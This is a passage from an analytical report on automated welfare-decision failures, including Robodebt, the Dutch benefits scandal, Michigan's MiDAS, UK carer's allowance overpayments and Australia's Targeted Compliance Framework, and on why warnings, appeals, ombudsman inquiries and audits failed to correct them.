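In questions published with the government's answers as Omtzigt and Van Huffelen's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2021), member of parliament Pieter Omtzigt complained that officials had kept the memo from almost everyone for two and a half years. PwC found that 24 employees had received it by email before mid-October 2020, but found no sign that the finance minister, the ministry's two most senior officials or Snel had. The investigation had some gaps, because one former manager refused an interview and Snel declined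 to let PwC search his private phone, saying it contained no work correspondence. In a 2020 letter, the Belastingdienst, the Dutch tax administration, conceded that critical signals from staff about CAF-11 had received attention far too late.

### What happened to the people who warned

Palmen left in May 2017, two months after writing the memo. One of her reasons was that she disagreed with a decision the managers had made around the turn of the year, before she wrote it. She had wanted a legal structure that answered directly to the management team, but they decided to place her role lower down, inside one of the department's four divisions. The timeline therefore doesn't support the conclusion that the department punished her for the memo. Her departure did leave the department without the person most likely to ask what had become of it. In 2019 nobody asked her to contribute to the factsheet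 that mentioned the memo.

In Australia the pressure was less formal. Anonymous public servants told the royal commission that they had felt silenced, and some had left the public service. Witnesses told the National Anti-Corruption Commission that Golightly routinely bullied subordinates, and that few dared to contradict her or bring her unwelcome news. They described the compliance division as a "graveyard" for careers, where superiors sent capable people who had fallen out of favour. Staff who had already lost favour had good reason not to voice doubts.

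### Concealment or haste

Holmes wrote of "dishonesty and collusion" to prevent the scheme's lack of a legal basis from coming to light. The main alternative explanation is that busy people in two departments each assumed somebody else had dealt with the problem. The two explanations should leave different evidence, because busy people tend to leave a warning unread or unanswered, while people who are hiding something will read it and then change what others see.

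Six people faced both Holmes's findings and the later corruption investigation, which reported in 2026:

| Person | Holmes's main finding | National Anti-Corruption Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Withnell | Deliberately misled cabinet | Corrupt conduct, for misleading Social Services |
| Wilson | Misled the Ombudsman | Corrupt conduct |
| Halbert | Misled the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |
| Musolino | Dishonestly withheld proper legal advice, then overstated the legal case | No corrupt conduct |
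| Campbell | Knew that cabinet was being misled; stopped the request for legal advice and the PwC report | No corrupt conduct |
| Morrison | Allowed cabinet to be misled by not making an obvious inquiry | No corrupt conduct |

The second investigation weakens the case for a broad conspiracy, but it does not simply overrule the first. It examined whether each person's conduct met the legal definition of corruption, and it agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of serious maladministration.

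The evidence of concealment is strongest for early 2015, when Withnell read the objections and then removed the words that had prompted them. But the anti-corruption investigators were not satisfied that he had meant to mislead cabinet. Britton and Ryman sincerely thought that averaging the income of people who did not reply was no different from what the department had always done, and they may have persuaded him. Withnell said he had always believed this averaging was unlawful. The investigators doubted this, partly because neither Britton nor Ryman could remember him saying so.

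Haste and divided responsibility explain why Withnell's false assurance was accepted. Social Services relied on it, Pratt relied on his staff, and ministers relied on the departments. The proposal was one of 51 from Morrison's portfolio. The committee met for four to six hours at a time and worked mostly from finance department summaries.

Holmes thought Morrison should still have noticed the contradiction between the brief he signed in February, which stated that the law would have to change, and the proposal he took to cabinet in March, which did not mention this. She also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him this use of averaging was an established practice. Morrison called her findings against him "wrong, unsubstantiated and contradicted by clear documentary evidence".

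The National Anti-Corruption Commission agreed with Morrison on the main point. It reasoned that if he had asked, Pratt would have asked Wilson, Wilson would have asked Kimber, and Kimber would have repeated what Withnell had told him. This is a good argument that the question would have made no difference in March 2015, but it doesn't settle whether Morrison should have asked it. The Commission also accepted his evidence that he had never said he wanted to avoid legislation.

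Divided responsibility explains later events less well. In March 2016 Wilson, McGuirk and a colleague attended a presentation in which Britton's slides showed that Human Services was using averaging. All three said they had not known about it before January 2017, and Holmes did not believe them. A draft legal opinion also went unused from August 2018 until the scheme ended, and haste cannot explain that because officials had plenty of time by then. But anyone who raised the problem would also have had to explain the previous three years, and fear of having to do so could have kept many people quiet without any agreement between them.

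In the Dutch case, careless record-keeping and narrow search rules account for most of what happened, although the request not to save the memo and the disappearance of the factsheet look like concealment. The ministry had archived the old factsheet, which is how members of parliament found out about the memo, and the managers had acted on the warning in 2017, though badly. The 2020 committee of the House of Representatives found that ministries had poor information systems, but had also released or withheld information to achieve a legal or political outcome.

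Palmen later became the state secretary responsible for compensating the parents. In September 2025, officials in the benefits service wrote a memo warning that the service was unlawfully withholding documents from the parents. The memo never reached Palmen, de Kruif reported in *Memo over niet-verstrekken toeslagenstukken bereikte staatssecretaris Palmen niet*. Her ministry replied that officials had discussed the memo internally and concluded that the service was following the rules.

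## Why complaints, appeals and audits did not correct the systems

When officials set aside warnings from their own staff, people outside the agency could still have caught the mistakes. All three schemes produced plenty of error signals, meaning any information showing that a system decides wrongly, such as complaints, appeals the agency lost or audit results. The agencies sometimes corrected the individual case, but they kept using the method that had caused the error.

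*Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026) explains that countries rely on different outside checks. Some hold public hearings before a rule takes effect, some let tribunals remake disputed decisions, and some leave the matter to the courts. Australia relies mainly on tribunals. All three approaches have failed in similar welfare cases around the world.

### Tribunal rulings that bound nobody

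An Australian who disputed a debt could ask the Department of Human Services for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. The tribunal's first tier heard cases in private and could replace the department's decision with its own. Either side could then appeal to the second tier, where the case would have become public.

From 2016, members of the tribunal's first tier set aside some averaged debts. On 8 March 2017, one ruling held that averaging, which was central to the scheme, was unlawful because it gave too little evidence to calculate a debt. The department did not appeal. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran its appeals branch, later accepted that not appealing amounted to admitting the ruling was correct, according to the Attorney-General's Department. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reported that Bundy had never read it. By 18 May,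 Annette Musolino, chief counsel of Bundy's department, had a list of cases that included the ruling, with a note that there were no grounds for appeal. She accepted that she had failed to set up a system for spotting legal problems in tribunal rulings.

A first-tier ruling settled only the case in front of the tribunal. According to Holmes, quoted in The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department "felt free to reject the reasoning" and went on averaging. The newspaper reports that the tribunal was not satisfied with an averaged debt in 431 cases and accepted averaging in 114. In the University of Sydney's *Unraveling Robodebt* (2023), Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the tribunal, counts 220 rulings against the scheme. The two counts probably use different definitions of a ruling against averaging.

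Carney thinks the government "gamed" the tribunal. An appeal would have made the rulings public and put the scheme at risk, so the government never lodged one. It also didn't tell all tribunal members about the earlier rulings or mention them in later cases, so a member could decide a case without knowing that colleagues had rejected the same method. Carney is not neutral, because the department had ignored his own rulings.

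Neglect explains the evidence from 2017 at least as well as strategy does. The official in charge had not read the main ruling, and Holmes blamed a culture that did not allow staff to reflect on serious challenges to the scheme. Neglect is a weaker explanation for 2018, when one of Carney's rulings reached Renée Leon, the new head of the department. She asked whether the department had made an error, and Musolino told her it had not. Some tribunal members accepted averaging, so the department could have argued in good faith that the others were wrong, but the proper way to do that was to appeal.

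### The Ombudsman's investigation

The Commonwealth Ombudsman can investigate without waiting for anyone to bring a case. The office began looking into Robodebt on 10 January 2017 after receiving a high volume of complaints, according to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). The department was also receiving so many complaints that its complaints system was under strain. Meanwhile, the government was using the media to hit back at critics, including individual recipients who had complained. Holmes called it an abuse of power for Alan Tudge, the minister, to use information about recipients in this way. It must also have made other people hesitate to complain.

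On 16 January, Serena Wilson and four colleagues from the Department of Social Services met the Ombudsman's staff. They did not mention that their department had held legal advice against averaging since 2014. The investigation was supposed to cover whether the scheme was lawful, but a Human Services official who attended the meeting later reported by email that the investigators were comfortable with the policy and would focus on how the department had carried it out. The email is in the National Anti-Corruption Commission's report.

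Two weeks later the Ombudsman's office sent Human Services an outline of its report and asked for comments, a normal way to catch factual mistakes. One official, Michael Robinson, saw it as a chance to "effectively co-write the report", since the investigators were short of time and could copy and paste the department's wording. His colleague Jonathan Hutson wanted to remove problem areas, particularly the sections on accuracy and fairness. Hutson also objected to words such as "improve", because they implied something was wrong with the system.

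The legal advice took three requests to extract:

| Date (2017) | What the Ombudsman's office asked for | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| January | Human Services' legal advice on the online system | Advice about the process, which assumed that a person made each decision |
| 19 February | Any advice Social Services had on averaging, past or present | Only the new advice from January 2017, which supported averaging as a last resort |
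| 24 February | An explanation of a 2015 brief that mentioned changing the law | Both the 2014 and 2017 advice, with a false account of why they differed |

Two lawyers at Social Services had said that the February request covered the 2014 advice, and a draft reply included it. But on the afternoon of 23 February Wilson approved a version without the advice. The Ombudsman's staff learned that something was missing only because Human Services had separately given them the brief that Scott Morrison signed in 2015. When they asked about it, Social Services claimed that Human Services had adjusted the scheme to meet its concerns.

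By 1 March the Ombudsman's office held written advice that averaging might not be lawful, and an explanation it could have asked an outside lawyer to check. The acting Ombudsman, Richard Glenn, still had doubts. According to InDaily's *Dept kept documents about robodebt legality from Ombudsman inquiry* (2023), he later testified that he should have referred the department to a tribunal, and the final report omitted questions about legality that were in a draft.

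The Ombudsman's April 2017 report included an appendix with a letter from Finn Pratt, the head of Social Services. Pratt wrote that he was satisfied the scheme met legislative requirements, but he had not checked. The Ombudsman gave this assurance substantial weight. The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious to senior ACT* reported Holmes's finding that the report had given the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy", partly by not commenting on the law.

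Both departments then cited the report to defend the scheme. Michael Keenan relied on it when he became minister, after receiving a brief that attributed conclusions to the report that were not in it. Even the National Anti-Corruption Commission summarised the report in 2026 as a determination that the scheme complied with the law.

The Ombudsman had a second chance to address legality in February 2019, when a draft follow-up report included a section on it. Leon replied that the legal position was "not uncertain" and warned that the section might affect a court case. On 13 March the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, agreed to remove the section. Two weeks later government lawyers advised that the claimant in that case had good prospects. Manthorpe sent Leon the final version on 29 March, and she did not correct what she had told him.

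Holmes blamed the two departments for thwarting one of the best opportunities to end the scheme. AUSPUBLAW's *Beyond 'quiet criticism'* (2023) puts more weight on the Ombudsman's passive approach, which left victims dependent on the courts. The departments' deception explains that passivity well in the early weeks of the 2017 investigation, but less well after 1 March. By then the Ombudsman had received two conflicting legal opinions from the department it was investigating, and so had good reason to get a third from someone else.

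### The court cases of 2019

A court can act only when someone brings it a dispute. Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt in the Federal Court on 4 February 2019, more than three years after the scheme began. Five days later the department recalculated the debt. Recalculation can prevent a ruling, because if it removes the debt, the court may have nothing left to decide. Holmes concluded that the department's strategy was to prevent the court from ruling on averaging and to avoid revealing its position.

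Deanna Amato filed a second case on 6 June. By October the department had the Solicitor-General's opinion that averaging was unlawful, and its barristers advised that it had no properly arguable defence to Amato's claim and should make every effort to settle. On 27 November Justice Jennifer Davies made orders in Amato's favour. According to Carney's summary of the orders, the decision to raise the debt was legally irrational because there had been no evidence capable of proving the debt.

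The government had announced eight days earlier that it would stop raising debts from averaging alone, so the cases had much of their effect before the court decided anything. Several hundred tribunal rulings had not forced the department to ask its lawyers whether its position was defensible, but it had to ask them whether it could win against Masterton, and their answer led to the Solicitor-General's opinion.

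### When the highest court shared the error

Dutch parents could get a public ruling from the Council of State, the highest administrative court, but for years the rulings went against them. Until October 2019 the court read the law as all or nothing. Lower courts and the tax authorities could rely on that reading, and a lawyer would have had little reason to encourage a parent to appeal. Parents could still win on procedure, as in one of the CAF-11 cases in March 2017, but that did not change the all-or-nothing rule.

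Parents also normally had to wait for a decision on their objection before they could go to court, and the benefits department left some objections unanswered for two years.

The Council of State reviewed its own rulings and concluded in 2021 that it had kept to its strict reading of the law for too long. In the court's defence, the law had no hardship clause, and judges are supposed to apply the law that parliament passes. But parliament had not changed the relevant provisions when the court reversed its position in 2019, so the more lenient reading had presumably been available all along.

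The National Ombudsman's 2017 report showed what had happened to several hundred families but, as is usual when an investigation starts from complaints, could not show how many others were in the same position. The tax authorities could therefore treat those families as an isolated case for another two and a half years.

### Michigan's audits

In Michigan, people accused of fraud could take their case to an administrative law judge. A state audit published in February 2016 found that judges upheld the agency in only 8 per cent of fraud cases and reversed, modified, dismissed or sent back the other 92 per cent, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed*. In cases that did not involve fraud, judges sided with the agency 21 per cent of the time.

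The audit also described a system that approved benefits, paid them, and later reversed its own approvals. The agency then demanded the money back from the claimant, along with a penalty if it alleged fraud. FOX 17 reported that a second audit that April found the agency needed to do better at telling people their benefits were in question.

Judges were therefore rejecting most of the accusations they heard, but they were hearing them slowly. The number of appeals waiting for a hearing, not all of which concerned fraud, peaked at more than 26,000 in April 2015, a year and a half after MiDAS began. The delay made the system harder to monitor, because the agency could not learn anything about its error rate from an appeal until a judge decided it. Deb Fragel, who helped unemployed people with their cases, told FOX 17 that claimants took time off work for hearings in person, only to learn that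 the case was being dismissed.

The audits came too late to stop the automated fraud decisions, because the agency had already ended them in August 2015. The agency accepted the February audit's findings in general and said it had already started on most of the recommendations. Audits can establish how a system failed with better evidence than individual complaints offer, but an auditor who examines a completed period will usually report after the damage is done.

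### What appeal figures can show

Officials sometimes treat a small number of appeals as a sign that decisions are sound. Wilson seems to have done so at the January 2017 meeting with the Ombudsman's staff. According to a colleague's notes, she mentioned that officials could see the appeals data and that the matter had not become an issue until late 2016.

Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions and gets 40,000 of them wrong. If 5 per cent of the people it has wronged appeal, there will be 2,000 appeals. If 90 per cent of those succeed, reviewers will overturn 1,800 decisions:

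100,000 × 0.40 × 0.05 × 0.90 = 1,800

That is 1.8 per cent of all decisions. An agency that treated this figure as its error rate would underestimate its errors by a factor of 22. In the Robodebt case, the 431 rulings amount to about one for every thousand people with averaged debts, although the government later cancelled all of those debts.

People had good reasons not to appeal. Schneider reports in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that the debt letters did not explain how the department had calculated the debt, and during some periods did not include a telephone number. Some recipients felt pressured to borrow or draw on their retirement savings to pay. Many had moved or no longer received benefits, and did not know they had a debt.

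By contrast, the overturn rate among people who appeal will usually be higher than the error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. In the table, Agency A is the agency from the example, and Agency B makes far fewer mistakes but has better-informed claimants. At both agencies, appeals against wrong decisions succeed 90 per cent of the time, and appeals against correct decisions always fail.

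| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| All decisions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 40,000 | 5,000 |
| Appeals against wrong decisions | 2,000 (5%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Appeals against correct decisions | 600 (1%) | 190 (0.2%) |
| Decisions overturned | 1,800 | 900 |
| Overturned, as a share of all decisions | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Overturned, as a share of appeals | 69% | 76% |

Agency B is eight times as accurate and has the higher overturn rate. Let *e* be the share of decisions that are wrong, *a* the share of wrong decisions that people appeal, *b* the share of correct decisions that people appeal, and *s* the success rate of appeals against wrong decisions. The overturn rate among appeals is then

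*eas* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)*b*)

The overturn rate equals *e* if people appeal against right and wrong decisions equally often and reviewers catch every error, but neither condition is likely to hold. In the Dutch cases, *s* was close to zero for parents who challenged the all-or-nothing rule, because the court applied the same rule. The overturn rate would therefore have been close to zero however many families the rule had harmed. An agency can also keep cases out of the figures by conceding before a hearing.

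Michigan's 92 per cent covers only people who appealed, and a judge who dismisses a case or sends it back has not necessarily found the person innocent, so the figure is not an error rate. Judges also declined to uphold the agency in 79 per cent of the cases without fraud, so the figure may partly reflect how unemployment appeals in Michigan generally went. But the state re-examined some of the fraud findings itself and found 93 per cent of those wrong. Unless the appealed and re-examined cases were unusual in the same way, MiDAS was wrong about most of the people it accused.

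A random sample avoids these problems because it includes people who never complained. If Agency A carefully re-examined 400 randomly chosen decisions, it would find about 160 errors, and its estimate of the error rate would probably be within five percentage points of the true rate.

### Carer's allowance and the unread alerts

The agency that runs Britain's carer's allowance neglected warnings of errors from its own computers. The allowance goes to people who spend at least 35 hours a week caring for someone with a disability. In 2025/26 it was £83.30 a week, and a carer could earn up to £196 a week after tax and certain expenses. Anyone who earned a penny more lost the whole week's allowance.

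*Independent Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* (Sayce, 2025) examined why so many carers had ended up in debt. Since autumn 2018, the welfare department, DWP, had received alerts from tax data when a carer's earnings seemed too high. Staff processed only about half of these alerts between 2020/21 and 2023/24. The business case for the alerts included expected savings, and government auditors found that DWP could meet its savings targets by investigating about half of them.

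DWP was neglecting cases before the alert system existed. Between 2016 and 2018, data matching identified an average of 3,220 cases a month worth investigating, but managers asked the team to look at 380. In 2019 DWP told a parliamentary committee that the new system would prevent overpayments.

The longer DWP took to act, the more carers owed. A carer who earns £1 over the limit every week owes £333.20 if DWP acts after four weeks. After a year, the carer has earned £52 too much and owes £4,331.60. In 2023/24, DWP identified 339 new overpayments of more than £10,000, though not all of them came from earnings. The business case counted recovered overpayments as savings, so DWP could let a debt grow for years and still report a saving when it got the money back.

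A simple algorithm ranked the alerts for staff. It was supposed to put first those most likely to lead to a change in the carer's award, but it did not account for how far over the limit someone's earnings were. DWP deleted an alert after 187 days if nobody had acted on it and no new one had arrived for the same person. A new alert restarted the 187-day period, and one alert reportedly stayed in the queue for more than five years.

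Some evidence suggests that the ranking did not work well. In 2024/25 DWP processed 76 per cent of alerts. If staff had already been seeing the best alerts first, the additional ones should have been less productive. Yet 29 per cent of investigations detected or prevented an overpayment, compared with 30 per cent the year before and 25 per cent in 2022/23. The alerts DWP had been leaving unread were probably about as useful as the ones it read.

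Some press coverage compared the affair with the Post Office scandal, in which faulty accounting software led to the prosecution of innocent branch managers. Sayce found no evidence that the earnings data were wrong and so rejected the comparison. DWP has since received funding to process every new alert and clear the backlog.

Acting on alerts faster would have kept many debts small, but some would still have been wrong because staff were following faulty guidance. Sayce also found that DWP's 2020 guidance on averaging fluctuating earnings was inconsistent with the regulations. The government is now reassessing cases that the guidance may have affected, according to a ministerial statement published by the UK Parliament (2026). The reassessment covers overpayments from April 2015 to September 2025, as DWP's *Review of Carer's Allowance Overpayments* explains.

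## How software and law came apart in Australia's job-seeker penalties

Software that is lawful when an agency introduces it can become unlawful if parliament changes the law and nobody updates the software. This happened in Australia's Targeted Compliance Framework, which penalises unemployed people who miss appointments or other required activities. Between April 2022 and July 2024, the government unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people.

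The Commonwealth Ombudsman left the question of legality out of its Robodebt reports but addressed it in *Automation in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in August 2025, which concluded that two agencies had acted contrary to law. A second report, *Fairness in the Targeted Compliance Framework*, published in December 2025, examined the decisions that led up to the cancellations and what the agencies did for the people affected.

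### Demerits and zones

The framework began in July 2018. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (DEWR) sets the policy, and Services Australia pays the benefits and imposes the financial penalties. Most job seekers also deal with a provider, an outside organisation that DEWR pays to help them find work. The provider sets their tasks, such as applying for a certain number of jobs, and records a demerit if they miss a task without a valid reason.

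| Zone | How a job seeker gets there | What happens there |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Everyone starts here | The first demerit moves the person to the Warning Zone |
| Warning | One demerit | The provider interviews the person after three demerits, and Services Australia assesses them after five |
| Penalty | Five demerits in six months, and an assessment that the person can meet the requirements | The first failure costs one week's payment and the second costs two; the third cancels the payment |

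The interview and the assessment are meant to identify people whose tasks are unrealistic, and anyone found unable to meet the requirements goes back to the Green Zone. A person whose payment is cancelled has to wait four weeks and apply again. In 2025, the main unemployment payment was mostly between A$715 and A$837 a fortnight, below an estimated poverty line of A$978 for a single adult, so few recipients could have had savings to cover the wait.

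### From "must" to "may"

Until April 2022, the law said that officials "must" reduce or cancel the payment of someone who had persistently failed to meet their obligations and had no reasonable excuse. A Services Australia officer investigated the excuse. If the officer rejected it and recorded the failure, the software applied the penalty. With *F* for a persistent failure and *E* for a reasonable excuse, the rule for a third failure was:

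cancel if *F* and not *E*

The officer's answer settled the outcome, so it did no harm to leave the last step to the software.

On 8 April 2022 an amendment changed "must" to "may". Officials now had discretion, and had to consider whether cancellation was an appropriate response in the person's circumstances (*A*):

cancel if *F* and not *E* and *A*

For instance, if someone missed a morning appointment without a good excuse but turned up later the same day, an officer could now decide that this did not justify four weeks without income.

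The software kept applying the old rule and cancelled the payment as soon as an officer recorded a failure without an excuse. An officer was involved in every case, but the officers did not consider the new question, so nobody made the decision that the law now required.

The cancellations were unlawful because neither a person nor a program had exercised the discretion over whether to cancel. They were unlawful even for people whose payments an officer would have cancelled anyway after considering their circumstances. Automation alone did not make the cancellations unlawful, because Australian law lets DEWR use computer programs to make social security decisions. The courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion.

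There were 985 such decisions because some of the 964 people lost their payments more than once. An ombudsman's finding is an opinion without the force of a court ruling, but DEWR accepted all the recommendations in the first report. Its current head, Simon Duggan, also called the cancellations unlawful in *Update on work to return the Targeted Compliance Framework to lawful administration* (2026).

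### Why nobody changed the software

DEWR thought the amendment would only make the law match existing practice. Services Australia sometimes cancelled a payment, accepted an excuse shortly afterwards and restored the payment at once, and the new wording was meant to support this. DEWR told the Ombudsman that it had not planned or made any changes to its processes. But the amendment parliament passed created a much broader discretion than this purpose required.

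The department's policy team knew that software was cancelling payments. When it wrote the instructions for the amendment, it assumed that the department's lawyers knew how the automation worked. The lawyers, who later said the amendment had never been designed to support automated decisions, assumed that the policy team understood what the new wording implied. As a result, neither team connected the automatic cancellations with the unsuitable wording.

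Services Australia came close to finding the problem a year before the law changed. In April 2021, after receiving a draft of the bill, its staff asked for more detail about the removal of "must" and said a meeting was "critically important". They met with DEWR on 27 April. DEWR then wrote that processes would stay the same and that it understood from the discussion that nobody had identified any effects on Services Australia. It offered to reassess if any emerged. Services Australia raised no further concerns and could not show the Ombudsman any record of its own analysis.

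The bill was large and the agencies were in a hurry, which probably explains much of what went wrong at this stage. The Ombudsman attributes it to mistaken assumptions. With Robodebt, by contrast, an official had removed from the proposal the words that lawyers objected to.

### Why the checks missed it

Before each software release, DEWR tested whether the system followed its business rules, the written instructions that programmers turn into code. The Ombudsman could not establish that these tests also compared the system with the law. If a tester had entered the case of the missed morning appointment, the software would have cancelled the payment, as the old business rule required, and the test would have passed.

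Services Australia checked whether decisions had support in legislation, but it assumed that automated cancellation was lawful, so its checkers had no reason to flag these cases. The files would not have helped much, because an officer could record a sound finding about the excuse and leave no sign that a further question had been missed.

A document linking each condition in the Act to the matching business rule and code might have exposed the error. Anyone changing "must" to "may" could then have looked up which parts of the software depended on that word. The consulting firm Deloitte, which later reviewed the system for DEWR, found no such links.

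To strengthen safeguards, the same 2022 Act required the head of DEWR to issue a Digital Protections Framework, a legal instrument covering natural justice, human rights, transparency, freedom from bias, privacy and accessibility, but it set no deadline. DEWR drafted the instrument and consulted on it in 2022 and 2023, but postponed issuing it after the Robodebt commission reported, so that it would match the government's wider work on automated decisions. The Ombudsman replied that the department could have issued the instrument and revised it later.

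It is uncertain whether the instrument would have prevented the cancellations. The Ombudsman thought properly developing the instrument's safeguards could have reduced the risk. But DEWR said the draft largely put existing protections into law, and the error had gone undetected under those protections. An instrument that required the department to test its software against the Act would have been more likely to prevent the cancellations.

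### Ten months from warning to pause

DEWR learned of the problem by chance, when outside lawyers raised it while advising on something else.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Outside lawyers raise the problem with DEWR |
| Almost six weeks later | DEWR formally asks for advice |
| March 2024 | DEWR receives draft advice |
| 4 July 2024 | The head of DEWR pauses the cancellations without a public announcement |
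| September 2024 | The lawyers finalise their advice |
| 27 November 2024 | DEWR officials brief the Ombudsman's staff |
| 4 December 2024 | The head of DEWR informs the Ombudsman |
| 26 February 2025 | The head of DEWR tells a Senate committee that 964 people may be affected |

On 27 November, DEWR also briefed the Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare groups. According to ACOSS's *Immediate Action in response to potential illegality of Targeted Compliance Framework* (2024), officials said legal advice had led to the pause in July.

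The Ombudsman was unsure whether DEWR should have stopped the cancellations as soon as it heard of the risk, but thought the department knew enough to act once it had the draft advice in March. DEWR did at least act before the advice was final, whereas officials left the 2018 draft advice on Robodebt unused for more than a year.

The 985 cancellations took place over about 27 months, or roughly 37 a month. At that rate, about 350 of them happened after the first warning. DEWR had little reason to wait for certainty before pausing cancellations, because a pause meant only that a few dozen people a month kept a payment they might otherwise have lost. The Ombudsman wrote that DEWR appeared to have passed the risk to job seekers instead of taking it on itself.

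DEWR also had trouble stopping the software. On 24 September 2024, it paused a different kind of cancellation, which applies when someone with a suspended payment does not get back in touch within four weeks. Because of mistakes in the department's own processes, the system still cancelled the payments of another 45 people. More than a year later, DEWR was still holding back the cancellations for persistent failures by hand.

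The 2022 amendment also gave officials discretion over the one-week and two-week penalties. DEWR did not pause these penalties until 6 March 2025, eight months after it paused the cancellations. The Ombudsman's finding of unlawfulness covers only the cancellations.

### Deloitte's review

DEWR hired Deloitte in December 2024 to compare the computer system with the law and the department's policies. Deloitte's *Targeted Compliance Framework Statement of Assurance* (2025) said the firm could give no assurance about the integrity of the system's decisions. It found no evidence that the software had ever allowed for discretion.

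The system was designed around a rules engine, which lets staff change a rule without rewriting the program, but programmers had often written changes directly into the code. This left thousands of lines of duplicate, conflicting or needlessly complex code, and each new change risked affecting people's payments in unexpected ways. DEWR had no dedicated budget for maintaining the system, but Deloitte did not think this fully explained its condition.

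The department had already admitted to three "IT defects" that affected 1,326 people. The first kept people in the Penalty Zone too long, and the second moved people into it before they had completed their capability assessment. Deloitte concluded that these two were design flaws from 2018. The code worked as intended, but its designers had mistranslated the policy. The third defect arose when the department tried to fix the first, and it led to 99 wrongful penalties.

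Deloitte described the first defect as undetected from 2018 until 2023. However, the Ombudsman's timeline shows that DEWR's IT staff had identified part of the problem in April 2020 but did not release a fix until August 2023.

The review contained errors. In August 2025 Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, found that Deloitte's full report cited publications that did not exist, according to Storyboard18's *Deloitte to repay Australian govt over flawed $440,000 report aided by AI*. The article also lists *Deanna Amato v Commonwealth* as an invented court case. Amato did successfully challenge Robodebt in court, so the invented part was presumably something the report attributed to the case. Deloitte then disclosed that it had used a large language model. It agreed to repay the final instalment of its A$440,000 fee, according to City AM's *Deloitte refunds Australian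 government after AI ‘made up citations’ in report*. Deloitte (2025) admitted in a letter of apology that it had not followed appropriate review processes.

Deloitte says the corrections did not affect its findings. The main finding is credible because the Ombudsman reached a similar conclusion from the agencies' answers and documents. DEWR also accepted that its software did not properly reflect the law. The criticism of the code depends more on Deloitte's own interviews and analysis, so there is less to check it against.

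### How people reached the last step

First Nations people made up 46 per cent of those whose payments were unlawfully cancelled, but only about 16 per cent of the people using provider services. They were therefore about four and a half times as likely as other job seekers to lose their payments this way:

(0.46 / 0.16) / (0.54 / 0.84) ≈ 4.5

The software cancelled the payment of everyone who reached the last step, so the difference must have arisen earlier. Providers may have given First Nations people more demerits, for example, or officers may have accepted fewer of their excuses. The Ombudsman did not establish which. About a quarter of all the people affected had a recorded vulnerability such as mental illness, homelessness or serious difficulty with reading and language.

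Many of the earlier decisions were wrong or doubtful. Between April 2022 and July 2024, Services Australia investigated 18,170 failures that providers had reported for people in the Penalty Zone, and rejected 27 per cent of them, or about 4,900. The agency routinely investigated these cases before any penalty, whether or not the person complained. The success rate of Robodebt appeals covered only people who appealed, so the 27 per cent figure is a better guide to the providers' error rate than the appeals figure was to Robodebt's.

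The most common reasons for rejecting a report were that a medical condition had prevented the person from complying (21 per cent) and that the person had confused the requirement with another or got the date, time or place wrong (also 21 per cent). In 7 per cent of rejected cases, there had been no failure.

These people had usually lost money temporarily before anyone checked. In the Green and Warning Zones, a job seeker has five business days to give a reason or get back in touch before a suspension begins, but in the Penalty Zone the suspension is immediate. The Commonwealth Ombudsman recommended that the agencies review this, ideally to give everyone the five days. According to a published summary of the report, both agencies accepted every recommendation, but Services Australia marked this one "not accepted" because DEWR decides suspension policy.

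The capability assessments raise a similar concern about the tasks providers set. Services Australia assessed 3,820 people between July and September 2024 and found that 51 per cent were not capable of meeting their plans. A draft of the Ombudsman's report described this as overturning the providers' decisions, but the agency objected and the final version dropped the phrase. The objection is reasonable because in 60 per cent of these cases the person had disclosed something new. Even so, about half the people assessed had collected enough demerits to risk the Penalty Zone under plans they could not follow.

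DEWR could have used these figures to find careless providers, but the Ombudsman could not tell whether it did. In the two years to July 2024, the department sent providers 11 warning notices and put one provider on a performance improvement plan, among other measures. In 2023–24 alone, providers issued 1,373,295 payment suspensions.

### Compensation

DEWR reviewed all 985 cancellations and decided to compensate people only if a lawful decision would have left their payment in place. It recommended compensation for 603 people from its own records and invited the other 361 to send more information. Only 54 did, and 37 of those succeeded. A second review of the records added 11 more people.

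By 1 December 2025, DEWR had recommended paying A$936,124.80 to 651 people, and 604 of them had received a total of A$872,963.80. They received an average of about A$1,445 each, roughly the four weeks of benefit they had lost. Anyone who had also paid late fees or borrowed money had to make a separate claim, and nobody had done so by that date.

The department argued that the government's compensation scheme requires it to assess each person's actual loss. This argument has some force, since a person who would have lost the payment under a lawful decision arguably lost no money because of the error. But DEWR had to guess what officers would have decided, in some cases more than three years earlier, if they had exercised their discretion. When its records did not settle the matter, the job seeker had to find the evidence.

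The Ombudsman found this neither fair nor reasonable. DEWR's first letter did not tell people when the cancellation happened. In February 2025, seven months after the pause, Services Australia also sent a letter warning that another failure could lead to cancellation. The Ombudsman thought the agencies should have asked people about all their losses, including stress, before deciding what to pay.

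### The return of the penalties

On 19 October 2026, DEWR announced that two parts of the framework would restart a week later. Payments would again be cancelled when someone did not get back in touch within four weeks, and suspended when someone refused a suitable job. Duggan had made the restart conditional on successful testing and said DEWR was making the necessary IT changes, improving its guidance for decision-makers and adding safeguards.

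The power used to make the 985 unlawful decisions remains on hold. Duggan expects it to return in the first quarter of 2027, after DEWR has built human involvement into the process and made sure that officials apply discretion where the law requires it.

Cancellations for failing to get back in touch affect far more people. In *Advocacy organisations alarmed by return of Centrelink payment cancellations*, a joint statement with four other advocacy groups, the Antipoverty Centre (2026) reports that officials cancelled more than 80,000 payments under those rules in a single year before the pause. One of the groups, Economic Justice Australia, estimates from its own analysis that about 310,000 people lost payments unlawfully, over 300 times the number in the Ombudsman's finding. The Ombudsman noted the concern but did not investigate it. However, DEWR has confirmed that the software miscounted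 the four weeks, giving people two days too few. In October 2026, it began inviting people affected by incorrect cancellations to claim compensation.

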